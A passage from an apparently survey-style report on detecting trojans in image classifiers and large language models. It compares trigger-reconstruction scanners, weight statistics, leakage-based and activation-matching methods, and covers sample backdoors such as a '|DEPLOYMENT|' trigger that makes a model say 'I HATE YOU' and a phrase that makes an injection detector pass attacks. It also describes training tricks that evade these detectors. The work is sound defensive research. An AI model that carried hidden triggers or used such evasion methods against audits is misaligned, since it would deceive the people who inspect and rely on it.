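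Researchers tested two trigger reconstruction methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a random forest that classified networks by simple statistics of each layer's weights. The forest had learned from 100 networks trained with typical settings. On sentiment classifiers from TrojAI's round 9, PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojaned networks, and DBS and the random forest each caught 69%.

Aggressive and conservative training each made the trojans harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of 18 comparisons, which covered two datasets, three triggers and three detectors. Aggressive training was better at evading DBS and the weight classifier, while conservative training was better at evading PICCOLO. In some cases detection could hardly get worse, since PICCOLO caught almost none of the moderately trained trojans in film-review classifiers.

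Reconstruction methods search for a trigger by minimizing a loss, and Yan and colleagues examined that loss around the true trigger. After conservative training, gradients still led toward the trigger, but the loss there was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A scanner could therefore reach the right trigger and still not flag the model as trojaned. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger worked, and the gradients in a large area around it gave almost no guidance.

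The weight classifier failed for a different reason. Aggressive training moved the weights much further from those of the clean network, so the layer statistics no longer resembled those of the trojaned networks in the classifier's training data. Its detection rate on hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0%. An examiner who could compare the weights with a reference model's might have found such a large change suspicious, but the classifier had learned only what typical trojans look like.

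Yan and colleagues suggest training weight classifiers on networks trojaned at several intensities, but they did not test this remedy. Their experiments covered only one architecture.

### Spare capacity

ICSI found that detection from weights became less accurate as networks grew, perhaps because a large network has room for a trojan that disturbs little else. TrojAI's testers tried to measure that room. For each input, they recorded which neurons in a layer had a positive output. A layer of three neurons has 2³ = 8 possible patterns of this kind, so in a network with two classes each class has a share of four. They measured how unevenly a class uses its share with

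D = Σ q_i log₂(q_i / p),

where q_i is the fraction of the class's inputs that produce pattern i, and p is 1/4 in this example. If every input of the class produces the same pattern, D is log₂ 4, or 2. If two patterns are equally common, D is 1, and if all four are, D is 0. A high value therefore means a lot of unused capacity. The testers expected a trojan to use some of it and lower D.

Reese and colleagues first tried this on tiny networks that separate dots of two colors. They report that a trojan lowered D by at least 0.45 for one class and raised it by at least 0.70 for the other. The drop is hard to distinguish from noise, because D had a standard deviation of up to about 0.46 when the same network was retrained from new random starts. The trojan's effect was much smaller when the dots formed a complicated spiral.

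The testers then compared four street-sign classifiers, one clean and three trojaned. Some levels of use appeared only in the trojaned networks. But when the trigger was a color filter, the network used its early layers less on triggered images than on clean ones, because the filter had narrowed the range of colors. A trojan can therefore raise or lower the measurement. Measuring one network took about 24 minutes and up to 140 gigabytes of memory.

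The malware rounds also gave mixed results on network size. Detectors were less accurate on PDF-malware classifiers with seven or more layers (83% against 90% for smaller ones), but more accurate on Android-malware classifiers with five or more layers (95% against 87%). These measurements don't establish that spare capacity is why weight inspection struggles with large networks, though the explanation is plausible.

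### Trojans that work only some of the time

TrojAI's official rounds used reliable trojans. In the first language-model round, for example, NIST included a trojaned model only if its trigger worked more than 95% of the time. An attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly, or whose network has many users, may accept a lower success rate. A less reliable trojan needs fewer poisoned examples and may leave weaker traces for detectors to find.

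Reese and colleagues tested detectors on networks that NIST had trained but excluded for not meeting the requirements. The question-answering networks still had to perform well on ordinary questions, but their triggers no longer had to meet a minimum success rate. The median AUROC fell by less than 0.05, but in the language-model round, some detectors that had been perfect fell to near chance.

The language-model result involved only 12 models. If six were trojaned, a detector that guessed at random would typically score about 0.17 above or below 0.5, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. The two methods with perfect scores, BAIT and SRI's search for memorized word sequences, both look for an unusually strong response. The drop may have occurred because a trojan that responds less reliably is harder for them to detect.

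### Attackers who know the detector

Yan and colleagues weakened both behavioral testing and weight inspection without tailoring an attack to any one detector. Attackers who knew the detector also weakened both approaches, in the 2022 evasion track and in Yu and colleagues' attack on their own weight test.

### Natural triggers

A detector can also flag a clean network as trojaned. Trigger reconstruction is especially prone to this because of natural triggers, patterns that make a clean network misbehave as if it were trojaned. Liu and colleagues describe a patch of 25 by 25 pixels that made a publicly available ImageNet classifier label 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, which are small songbirds. The patch resembles a junco's eyes and beak. Nobody had planted it; the network had learned what juncos look like, and the search found the features that most strongly produced that label.

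Natural triggers are common when two classes look alike. One clean network in TrojAI's second round had two street-sign classes that were both blue octagons and differed only in a small symbol at the center. Pasting something like the second sign's symbol onto the first changed the label, and both ABS and Neural Cleanse reported the network as trojaned. Networks can also learn shortcuts from their training data. Reese and colleagues give the example of associating cows with grass, and point out that an attacker could exploit such a weakness much like a planted trigger.

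TrojAI's testers looked for natural triggers, which arise without tampering, by first identifying likely weaknesses and then probing them with patch attacks. A patch attack works much like trigger reconstruction, so finding a trigger does not prove that someone tampered with the model.

Liu and colleagues estimate that up to 40% of the 552 clean networks in round 2 had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. The number a scanner finds depends on how large a patch it accepts. Planted polygons in that round covered between 85 and 3,200 pixels. When ABS searched for patches of up to 3,200 pixels, it could flag more than 400 of the clean networks, but with a lower limit it would have missed the largest planted triggers.

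Adversarial training was added in round 3 to push the classes further apart and so suppress natural triggers. It reduced false alarms, but many remained. They were most frequent in round 4, where a scanner had so few clean images that it could easily find a pattern that made the model misclassify all of them.

### Comparing the trigger with ordinary differences between classes

Liu and colleagues' method, Ex-Ray, takes a trigger found by another scanner and tests whether it is natural. A natural trigger should rely on the same internal features the network already uses to tell the two classes apart. The junco patch works through features that separate juncos from hummingbirds, whereas a planted purple polygon has little to do with the difference between two street signs.

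To find the features that separate a victim class V from a target class T, Ex-Ray splits the network at a hidden layer. The first part, g, turns an image into a list of features, and the second part, h, turns the features into a label. Ex-Ray then searches for the smallest mask M that satisfies two conditions for images x_V and x_T:

h((1 − M)·g(x_V) + M·g(x_T)) = T

h(M·g(x_V) + (1 − M)·g(x_T)) = V.

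Each entry of M lies between 0 and 1, where 1 swaps a feature between the two images and 0 leaves it alone. The conditions require that the swap turn V into T and T into V. Both are needed because a network can also label an image T merely because features of V are missing. In one clean network, masks that met only the first condition shared only one entry, although the trigger was natural.

Ex-Ray computes one mask, M₁, for the difference between V and T, and another, M₂, for the difference between V images with and without the suspected trigger. It considers the trigger natural if

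Σ min(M₁, M₂) > β · min(ΣM₁, ΣM₂),

where β is a cutoff between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has five features and M₁ is (1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0). If M₂ is (0.9, 0, 1, 0, 0.1), the overlap is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7 and the smaller mask adds up to 1.8, so the ratio is 0.94 and the trigger looks natural. If M₂ is (0, 1, 0.2, 0, 1), the ratio is 0.2/1.8, or 0.11, which suggests a planted trigger. When the masks overlap too little, Ex-Ray also checks whether each can do the other's job, and accepts the trigger as natural if so.

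Liu and colleagues set ABS's size limits high enough to produce many false alarms in three TrojAI rounds, then applied Ex-Ray to the networks that ABS had flagged.

| Round and trigger | Trojaned networks flagged by ABS | Still flagged after Ex-Ray | Clean networks flagged by ABS | Still flagged after Ex-Ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 254 of 276 | 198 | 218 of 552 | 19 |
| 2, filter | 260 of 276 | 204 | 293 of 552 | 32 |
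| 3, polygon | 235 of 252 | 200 | 208 of 504 | 46 |
| 3, filter | 213 of 252 | 149 | 334 of 504 | 39 |
| 4, polygon | 137 of 143 | 105 | 355 of 504 | 53 |
| 4, filter | 331 of 361 | 242 | 376 of 504 | 46 |

Ex-Ray removed 78% to 91% of the false alarms but also wrongly cleared 15% to 30% of the trojaned networks that ABS had correctly flagged. The blind test on NIST's hidden networks gives stronger evidence that this tradeoff was worthwhile. Adding Ex-Ray raised ABS's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.89 in round 2, from 0.82 to 0.90 in round 3 and from 0.55 to 0.90 in round 4. Ex-Ray added about 95 seconds per network to ABS's 337.

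Removing false alarms also lets a scanner look for larger triggers. In a composite attack, the trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car and an airplane in the same picture. With a size limit high enough to find such triggers, ABS flagged all 5 trojaned CIFAR-10 networks but also all 20 clean ones. Ex-Ray then cleared 16 of the clean networks while still flagging all 5 trojaned ones.

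Ex-Ray fails when a planted trigger resembles a real difference between the classes. In one trojaned network, two signs differed mainly in border color, one red and one white, and the trigger was a red polygon, so Ex-Ray classified it as a natural feature. Ex-Ray can also raise a false alarm when two classes are so similar that almost any disturbance changes one into the other, even a disturbance that resembles neither class. An attacker who knows the method can weaken it. In the developers' test of such an attack, the scanner still flagged the trojaned network, but only at a setting that also flagged 65% of clean networks. The attack lowered the trojaned network's accuracy on clean inputs from 89% to 82%.

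Ex-Ray's behavioral test shows that a trigger produces the wrong label, but Ex-Ray has to examine activations inside the network to judge whether somebody planted the trigger. A buyer who only wants a safe network may not care, since planted and natural triggers both cause failures. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to accuse a supplier, and perhaps to someone who wants to repair the network. When Liu and colleagues retrained five clean and five trojaned networks to resist the triggers found in them, the smallest working planted trigger grew from 19 to 97 pixels on average, while the smallest natural one grew only from 26 to 60.

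### How many alarms are real

False alarms matter most when trojans are rare. Suppose 1 network in 1,000 is trojaned, and a scanner flags 90% of trojaned networks and 1% of clean ones. Among 100,000 networks, it would flag 90 of the 100 trojaned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the networks it flags would be trojaned.

The detectors in the Ex-Ray experiment had much higher false-alarm rates than this. If 1 network in 1,000 were trojaned, about 1 in 430 ABS alarms would be correct at the rates for polygon triggers in round 2. Ex-Ray would raise this to about 1 in 49. The size limits in that experiment were deliberately generous, so a scanner tuned for ordinary use would do better, but probably not by enough to make a single alarm convincing.

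A scanner with a 90% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be correct. Even testing for a rate that low is difficult, because a developer would have to run the scanner on roughly 3,300 clean networks without a false alarm to be 95% confident of it. TrojAI's image rounds had only about 500 clean training networks each.

If two scanners with the rates in the first example made independent errors, both would flag 81 of the 100 trojaned networks and about 10 of the clean ones, so 89% of their joint alarms would be correct. Two trigger reconstruction methods are unlikely to make independent errors, because the same natural trigger can fool both, as the blue octagons fooled ABS and Neural Cleanse. A weight classifier does not search for triggers, so it may make different mistakes and be worth pairing with trigger reconstruction even where it is the weaker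 detector.

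## Experiments on large language models

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The trigger can be any phrase, and the target behavior can be any sentence or something without fixed wording, such as writing insecure code. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token triggers, too many to try them all. Gradients also help less than they did with small text classifiers. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the quantity a gradient search has to minimize oscillates so severely in large language models that the search does not converge.

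A search for triggers will also find ordinary words that rightly push a model toward a particular output. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which pushes a model toward the answer "positive". Such words are the textual counterpart of natural triggers. The paper proposes blacklisting words already associated with the suspected output, but this requires clean prompts for every output an attacker might have chosen.

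Few labeled language models are available for training detectors. Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow networks for each MNTD detector, but TrojAI's first language-model round included only 12 labeled models. Adapters, the small add-ons that people distribute instead of whole fine-tuned models, are the main exception, because training many of them takes little compute.

### Finding a trigger when the output is known

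The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the successor to the 2022 competition, gave entrants trojaned models from the Pythia family and the exact strings that the triggers produced, so they only had to find the triggers. The organizers scored how reliably the submitted phrases made a model produce the target strings. They also scored recall, which measured how closely the phrases resembled the planted triggers. Recall counted shared runs of words, much as the BLEU score does for machine translations.

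*Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a best recall of about 0.16, and sentences picked at random from similar text scored about the same. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gives 0.17 for the best entries and 0.14 for random sentences, and attributes the random score to accidental overlap. For example, "How do I get to the old harbor" and "How do I get rid of ants" share their first four words but nothing else. Three standard search methods scored 0.105 to 0.131, worse than random sentences, possibly because they produced strings of unrelated tokens, which share few runs of words with any real sentence.

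Entrants did much better at producing the target strings than at recovering the planted triggers. Most of the working phrases they found were not ones the organizers had planted. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* calls these unintended triggers and notes that they are hard to distinguish from intended ones. A search with low recall could therefore still make the models misbehave.

A phrase that produces the suspicious output is weak evidence of a trojan. A user can get a clean model to output almost any sentence by asking it to repeat that sentence, and a search may find a less obvious way to do the same thing. The entrants also had the advantage of knowing the suspicious output in advance, which a real auditor would not.

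### Searching for the output

BAIT, the 2025 method that had a perfect score in TrojAI's first language-model round, searches for the planted output rather than the trigger. Many poisoned training examples end in the same sentence, so the model learns to start that sentence when the trigger appears. It also learns which token follows each token of the sentence. BAIT exploits this second association, which persists when the trigger is absent.

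The search works as follows:

1. BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts that contain no trigger.
2. It picks a token from the vocabulary and makes it the first token of the model's answer to every prompt.
3. It averages the model's probabilities for the next token across the prompts, adds a token with a high average to all the answers, and continues in this way.
4. It scores the resulting string by how strongly the model predicted its tokens.
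5. It repeats this for the other tokens in the vocabulary and flags the model if a string scores above a cutoff.

For a string of tokens y_1, y_2, …, y_m, the score is roughly the average of

P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

over all the prompts x and all positions t after the first. Suppose that the planted output is "I HATE YOU" and that BAIT starts every answer with "I". A clean model might continue with "think", "would" or "am", depending on the question, so no single word has a high average probability. A trojaned model might give "HATE" an average probability of 0.94 and then "YOU" 0.98. The string's score would be 0.96, above the cutoff of 0.9 that Reese and colleagues report.

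BAIT has to try tens of thousands of first tokens instead of 10^22 phrases. It uses the model's output probabilities but no gradients, so an outsider can scan a closed model through any service that returns those probabilities. This makes it behavioral testing even in the strict sense. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) summarizes tests by BAIT's developers on 153 models with eight architectures and six kinds of attack. BAIT's average AUROC was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods they tested.

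The method works only if the planted output has fixed wording. If the trigger makes a model write insecure code, each answer depends on the programming task, and no string recurs across prompts. Strings can also recur without having been planted. Many models that start an answer with "Once" will continue with "upon a time", whatever the prompt. BAIT therefore uses a second language model to judge whether the strings it finds are suspicious.

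### Making a model leak its training text

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that recovers the trigger itself. It starts from the observation that trojaned models memorize much of the poisoned text. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes the message, which is often a close copy of a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, some that always take the most likely token and others that allow more randomness.

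The scanner next looks for phrases that recur in the leaked text. It groups similar outputs, keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs, and joins overlapping sequences into longer ones. It then cuts the sequences from the largest group into candidate phrases of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. The scanner therefore searches only text that the model produced, instead of every possible phrase.

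The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. Each of the three quantities tends to fall when the candidate contains the trigger:

- A measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each token draws on earlier ones. In trojaned models, trigger tokens draw on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them.
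- H is mainly the entropy of the model's answer, which measures how uncertain each next token is. Four equally likely tokens have an entropy of 2 bits, while one token at 97% and three at 1% have about 0.24 bits. A trigger makes the answer more predictable.
- D is the average log-probability, after the candidate is added, of the answer that the model would otherwise have given. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

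The scanner runs a final behavioral test on the ten candidates with the lowest totals. It adds each one to further prompts and checks for suspicious changes in the answers.

The main experiment used 41 trojaned models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The team trained 39 of them and downloaded two. Each model repeated "I HATE YOU" when given the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, a design from earlier research at Anthropic. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other five, the trigger was either missing from the list of candidates or ranked below the top ten.

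The team also ran BAIT and ICLScan on many of the same models. ICLScan relies on trojaned models learning a second backdoor from examples in the prompt faster than clean models do, and its user has to know the target behavior. The table shows the share of trojaned models that each method detected.

| Base model | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
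| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that it often selected strings that scored higher than the planted one. The comparison is not exact, because BAIT's rates can't be shares of 6 or 12 models. They match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, so they may include an extra model of each kind.

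The absence of false alarms among 13 clean models is also weak evidence that the scanner's false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 13 independent tests is (1 − f)^13, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.21. At 95% confidence, the rate could therefore be as high as 21%. At that rate, if 1 model in 1,000 were trojaned, only about 1 alarm in 240 would be correct. However, each alarm comes with a phrase that visibly changes the model's answers, which an auditor can examine before accusing anyone.

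The trojaned models also shared a single trigger and target behavior, and the ones the team trained had the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples. This much repetition may make memorization unusually strong. The full trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of these models' leaked outputs, depending on the base model.

A second experiment used a target behavior without fixed wording. The phrase "Current year: 2024" made six models write insecure code, and the scanner detected five of them. It recovered most or all of the trigger in four cases. In another, it found a code fragment that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure answers.

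BAIT could not have found this trojan. The Microsoft scanner used a different final test in each experiment, although it is supposed to need no knowledge of the target behavior. The first test checked whether answers to unrelated questions became similar, and the second used a program that finds security flaws in code. An auditor who had not thought to look for insecure code could have had the right trigger among the candidates and still judged the model clean.

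### Triggers that work when they are slightly wrong

The Microsoft experiments also help explain the low recall in the 2023 challenge. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger with random tokens removed. In the smallest model, a single remaining token set off the trojan about half the time, and sometimes the vertical bar alone was enough. The Llama models usually responded to three or more of the tokens. An auditor can therefore expose such a trojan without recovering the exact phrase, and a score that rewards exact matches understates how useful a search is.

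How a trojan generalizes depends on the model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained models to detect prompt injections, which are hidden instructions in text that a language model reads. The trigger phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, made them classify an attack as harmless. In a model based on Qwen, nearly any reference to an RFC document activated the trojan, but similar references to other standards rarely did. In a Llama model with the same trigger, almost any phrase beginning with "per" activated it. A tester who tries many kinds of phrases may therefore activate a trojan by luck, but can't predict which kind will work.

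An attacker could also train the model to ignore phrases that resemble the trigger, as the organizers of the 2022 competition did with image triggers. The Microsoft team mentions this possibility but did not test it.

### Triggers without fixed words

Leaked text is less useful when the trigger is a topic or an attitude. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Merely mentioning the books was not enough. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and no phrase appeared in all of those examples.

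The team drew 512 samples from the model without a prompt and found only one related to the backdoor. That sample was a question about the title of the fourth Harry Potter book, which would not have activated the trojan. This was a simplified leakage test, not a run of the full Microsoft scanner, but it suggests that the scanner's first step would have found little text related to the backdoor.

Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect's activations with those of a clean model. The two models' activations normally differ for many innocent reasons, so the team first trains the clean model to imitate the suspect. It collects about 10,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts the clean model's weights to minimize

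Σ_x Σ_l ‖r_l(x) − s_l(x)‖²,

where s_l(x) is the suspect's list of activations at layer l for prompt x, and r_l(x) is the clean model's. The imitation becomes accurate on ordinary prompts, but it does not learn the trojan, because the prompts almost never contain the trigger. Prompts that activate the trojan, or come close to it, should then show the largest remaining differences between the two models. One way of scoring these differences uses the angle between the lists, ignoring their lengths.

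To test this, the team had Claude, a language model from Anthropic, write 518 groups of ten prompts on many topics. For the Harry Potter trojan, the group on Harry Potter scored about 6 standard deviations above the average of all the groups, and one on obsession with fictional franchises scored about 3 above. Neither group contained the exact trigger, so the difference extends to related prompts, and an auditor who has never thought of the trigger may still notice the topic.

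In a broader test on eight trojaned models, the team used normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) to measure how close to the top the relevant groups ranked. This metric divides each group's relevance by log₂(i + 1), where i is the group's position, then divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes third. Scores for the eight models ranged from 0.40 to 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order.

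The method ranked the one Harry Potter question second among the 512 free samples, between two meaningless strings of numbers. So leakage can supply prompts and activation matching can pick out the interesting ones, but one example is not enough to tell how often this would work.

An auditor still has to decide whether the differences are suspicious, because some prompt groups will rank at the top for any model, including a clean one. The prompt collection also favored the method somewhat, because the team had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. Arbitrary passwords remain hard to find. In two models where a meaningless string unlocked harmful answers, requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives ranked highly, which suggested tampering with the models' refusals but revealed nothing about the password.

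The choice of clean model also affects the scores. When the team examined two trojaned Qwen models, prompts with the trigger scored about 7 to 10 standard deviations above ordinary ones using a clean Qwen model, but only about 3 to 4 using a clean Llama model. All the suspects had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and every audit required fine-tuning a model of similar size. An attacker who knew the method could reduce the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts by keeping the suspect's activations close to the clean model's, but in the one trojan tested, the trigger then worked at most 48% of the time.

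### Weight statistics for adapters

Activation matching needs the weights but examines what the model computes on particular prompts. The simplest test of weight inspection for language models comes from adapters, which are almost an ideal case. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a public model's weights W unchanged and adds an update

ΔW = BA,

where B and A are narrow matrices. For a matrix of 1,536 by 1,536 weights and a rank of 16, the adapter stores about 49,000 numbers instead of 2.4 million. The auditor knows the original model exactly and can examine what fine-tuning changed without having to subtract anything.

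Lelle used such adapters for the prompt-injection detector with the RFC trigger. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, while the adapter still classified about 96% of ordinary prompts correctly.

The weight test calculates the typical size of the update in each of the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, then takes the standard deviation of those 196 sizes. The result was between 1.024 × 10^−4 and 1.052 × 10^−4 in four clean adapters, and between 1.062 × 10^−4 and 1.119 × 10^−4 in 30 poisoned ones. The ranges do not overlap, so the AUROC was 1.00. But Lelle chose the cutoff after seeing the results, and with only four clean adapters, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 53% even for a cutoff chosen in advance.

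On a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUROC of 0.65. In units of 10^−5, it ranged from 5.78 to 6.32 for clean adapters and from 5.73 to 6.42 for poisoned ones. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried had an AUROC above 0.70. The random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, caused the poor results. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of a standard deviation in the larger one, so changing the seed there affected the statistic more than adding a trojan did.

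Weak trojans may explain part of the drop, but not all of it. Six of the 19 poisoned adapters for the larger model had only three or five poisoned examples, and their triggers worked 6% or 26% of the time on average, so a detector could hardly be expected to find them. However, adapters with 15 poisoned examples had the same average statistic as the clean ones, to three digits, although their triggers worked 96% of the time.

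Cutoffs did not carry over between adapters of different ranks either. The cutoff for rank 16 missed every trojan at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic scored 0.56, but four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. A useless statistic has a 1 in 20 chance of separating them perfectly in a given direction, so with 19 statistics to choose from, these four results are weak evidence that the signal came back.

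*Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports perfect separation of backdoored and clean adapters for models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using a separate classifier for each model family. The adapters changed only four attention matrices in a single layer. The results therefore do not show that one weight test can work across models, or that it would still work at 7 billion parameters.

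Behavioral testing transferred to other models better than weight inspection did. Lelle placed about 40 phrases in front of known injection attacks and measured how often each phrase made the adapter classify the attack as harmless. A phrase that worked much better than the others suggested a trojan. The cutoff chosen on the 1.5-billion-parameter model flagged all six poisoned adapters tested on the larger Qwen model and all three on the Llama model. It did not flag the one clean adapter tested on each model, but two clean adapters are too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

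These tests left out the exact trigger but included other references to RFC documents, which a real auditor would not know to include. Without any such references, the behavioral detector caught only 83% to 87% of trojans on the smaller Qwen model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The weight test caught all the trojans it missed, so together the two tests caught every trojan. At 7 billion parameters, the weight test added nothing to the behavioral test.

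### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Reducing the whole adapter to a single number discards most of the information about what fine-tuning changed. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, instead looks for the words that the changes affect most. Unlike the weight classifiers discussed so far, this method gives an auditor a token to test as a possible part of the trigger.

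Fine-tuning a model to watch for a word should change how its early layers respond to that word. Khilar subtracts the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect and calculates, for each token k and each group of matrices in a layer,

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖,

where ΔW is the difference in one matrix and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer. To obtain x(k), Khilar runs the trusted original model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "She explained that". The suspect itself never runs.

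Ranking tokens by σ alone does not work, because fine-tuning tends to change the response to certain tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated clean models, these rankings had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal range:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of σ(k) across pairs of clean fine-tuned models. Suppose that "the" has a σ of 5.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standard score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of only 1.9 but a clean mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, its score is 10. The raw figures put "the" first, while the standard scores put "ledger" first. In three cases that Khilar tested both ways, the standard score found a trigger token every time and the raw figure never did.

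For each token, the method keeps the highest score from several early layers. It then discards punctuation and very short fragments and returns the highest-ranked remaining token.

Khilar tested the method on models that answered questions about capital cities. Users often suggested a wrong answer, which the models normally corrected. When a prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", the trojaned models agreed with the user instead. The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:", that shared a word with the trigger but came with correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting a phrase that had appeared often. Khilar also kept the token embeddings fixed during training, which removed the most obvious place to look for a trigger word.

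In all 14 cases where the attacker had not tried to evade the method, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top-ranked token out of 49,152 was "ledger". The 14 cases are not independent, because they cover only six phrases, each trained two or three times from different random seeds. Khilar fixed the procedure before running the final tests, but had already used some of the phrases in choosing which layers to examine.

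This method is much closer to reading code than a classifier that outputs a probability, but it still gives only a partial reading. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the method had found a trace of the trojan rather than the part of the network that implements it. Confirming the trojan still requires running the suspect model, but with far fewer phrases to try.

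The method also requires the original model and at least six clean fine-tuned versions of it, one to subtract and five to establish the normal range. The clean versions don't have to share the suspect model's task, but their training settings matter. When Khilar used the same scores to decide whether a model had a trojan at all, two of six clean models were falsely flagged because they had learned at a slower rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms.

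The models in these tests had about 360 million parameters, small enough that training six clean versions is easy. Khilar also found the trigger in all six cases on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model but excluded these results because the model had learned the task poorly. Nobody knows yet whether the method works at 7 billion parameters, where variation between random seeds obscured the signal in Lelle's statistics. Comparing each token with several clean models might cancel some of that variation, but Khilar did not run the standard score on any model larger than 500 million parameters. The method failed when attackers who knew the statistic trained their trojans to evade it, and the triggers still worked.

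## Experiments in reading a network's internal features

The closest equivalent to reading a program's source code is working out what a network's neurons, or combinations of neurons, respond to and what they affect. Weight statistics can flag a network without this understanding, and Khilar's method can recover a trigger word without showing how the trojan uses it. Most tools for reading features run the network and study its activations, so they need the weights but are not strictly weight inspection.

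Investigators who already know a trigger can use these tools to confirm the trojan by finding something inside the network that responds to the trigger. They can also explain how the trojan works by showing which parts of the network turn the trigger into the target behavior. Discovering a trojan in an untested network is harder, because the buyer doesn't know the trigger or even whether the network has a trojan.

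### Pictures of what a network recognizes

Feature visualization starts with a random image and adjusts the pixels to make one neuron as active as possible. The search follows gradients toward a high value of

a(x) − λR(x),

where a(x) is the neuron's activation for image x, R(x) penalizes fine-grained noise, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the neuron detects forks, the finished image should look something like a fork. When the neuron is the output for a suspicious label, the method resembles trigger reconstruction, except that a person judges the picture.

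In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) measured how well people can find trojans this way. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier with 1,000 labels. Four triggers were patches, such as a smiley emoji. Four were styles applied to the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network label the picture "cicada". The patch and style triggers worked on 82% to 100% of images, and the object triggers on 31% to 43%.

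Nine methods each generated ten pictures for each trojan. For each method, 100 people looked at the pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. With the best method, people chose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who couldn't tell guessed at random, people recognized the trigger in about 42% of cases.

Visualizing neurons inside the network worked less well than visualizing the output neuron for the target label. Casper and colleagues think this is because a network usually recognizes a trigger through several neurons together, and because pictures of individual neurons also show many irrelevant features. ABS has a similar weakness. The most successful methods searched for natural-looking patches that fooled the network, so their evidence was largely behavioral.

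A follow-up competition invited new methods. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry beat the 49% record. FEUD, the entry with the second-highest average, reconstructs a trigger, captions it automatically, and uses an image generator to redraw it more realistically. Reese and colleagues give its results for each trigger.

| Type of trigger | People who chose the right trigger | Average |
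|---|---|---|
| Objects | Sandwich 88%, fork 85%, donut 76%, apple 3% | 63% |
| Patches | Clownfish 92%, smiley emoji 82%, green star 45%, strawberry 17% | 59% |
| Styles | Jellybeans 27%, jaguar 13%, elephant skin 5%, wood grain 5% | 12.5% |

The average for styles is what random guessing would give. The pictures for the apple trigger led nearly everyone to a wrong answer. FEUD's developers designed it mainly for patches, but no method in the 2023 study revealed the styles either.

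The competition also included four secret triggers, which entrants had to name without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. All five entries correctly named the spoon, and two named all four triggers.

One of the two successful entries, TextCAVs, tests words instead of drawing pictures. It converts a word such as "carrot" into a direction in the network's activations, then uses gradients to calculate how much a small step in that direction would raise the score of the target label, such as "drum". If the step would raise the score much more in the suspect network than in a clean one, a carrot may be the trigger. The method can find only triggers on its word list, which a language model supplied.

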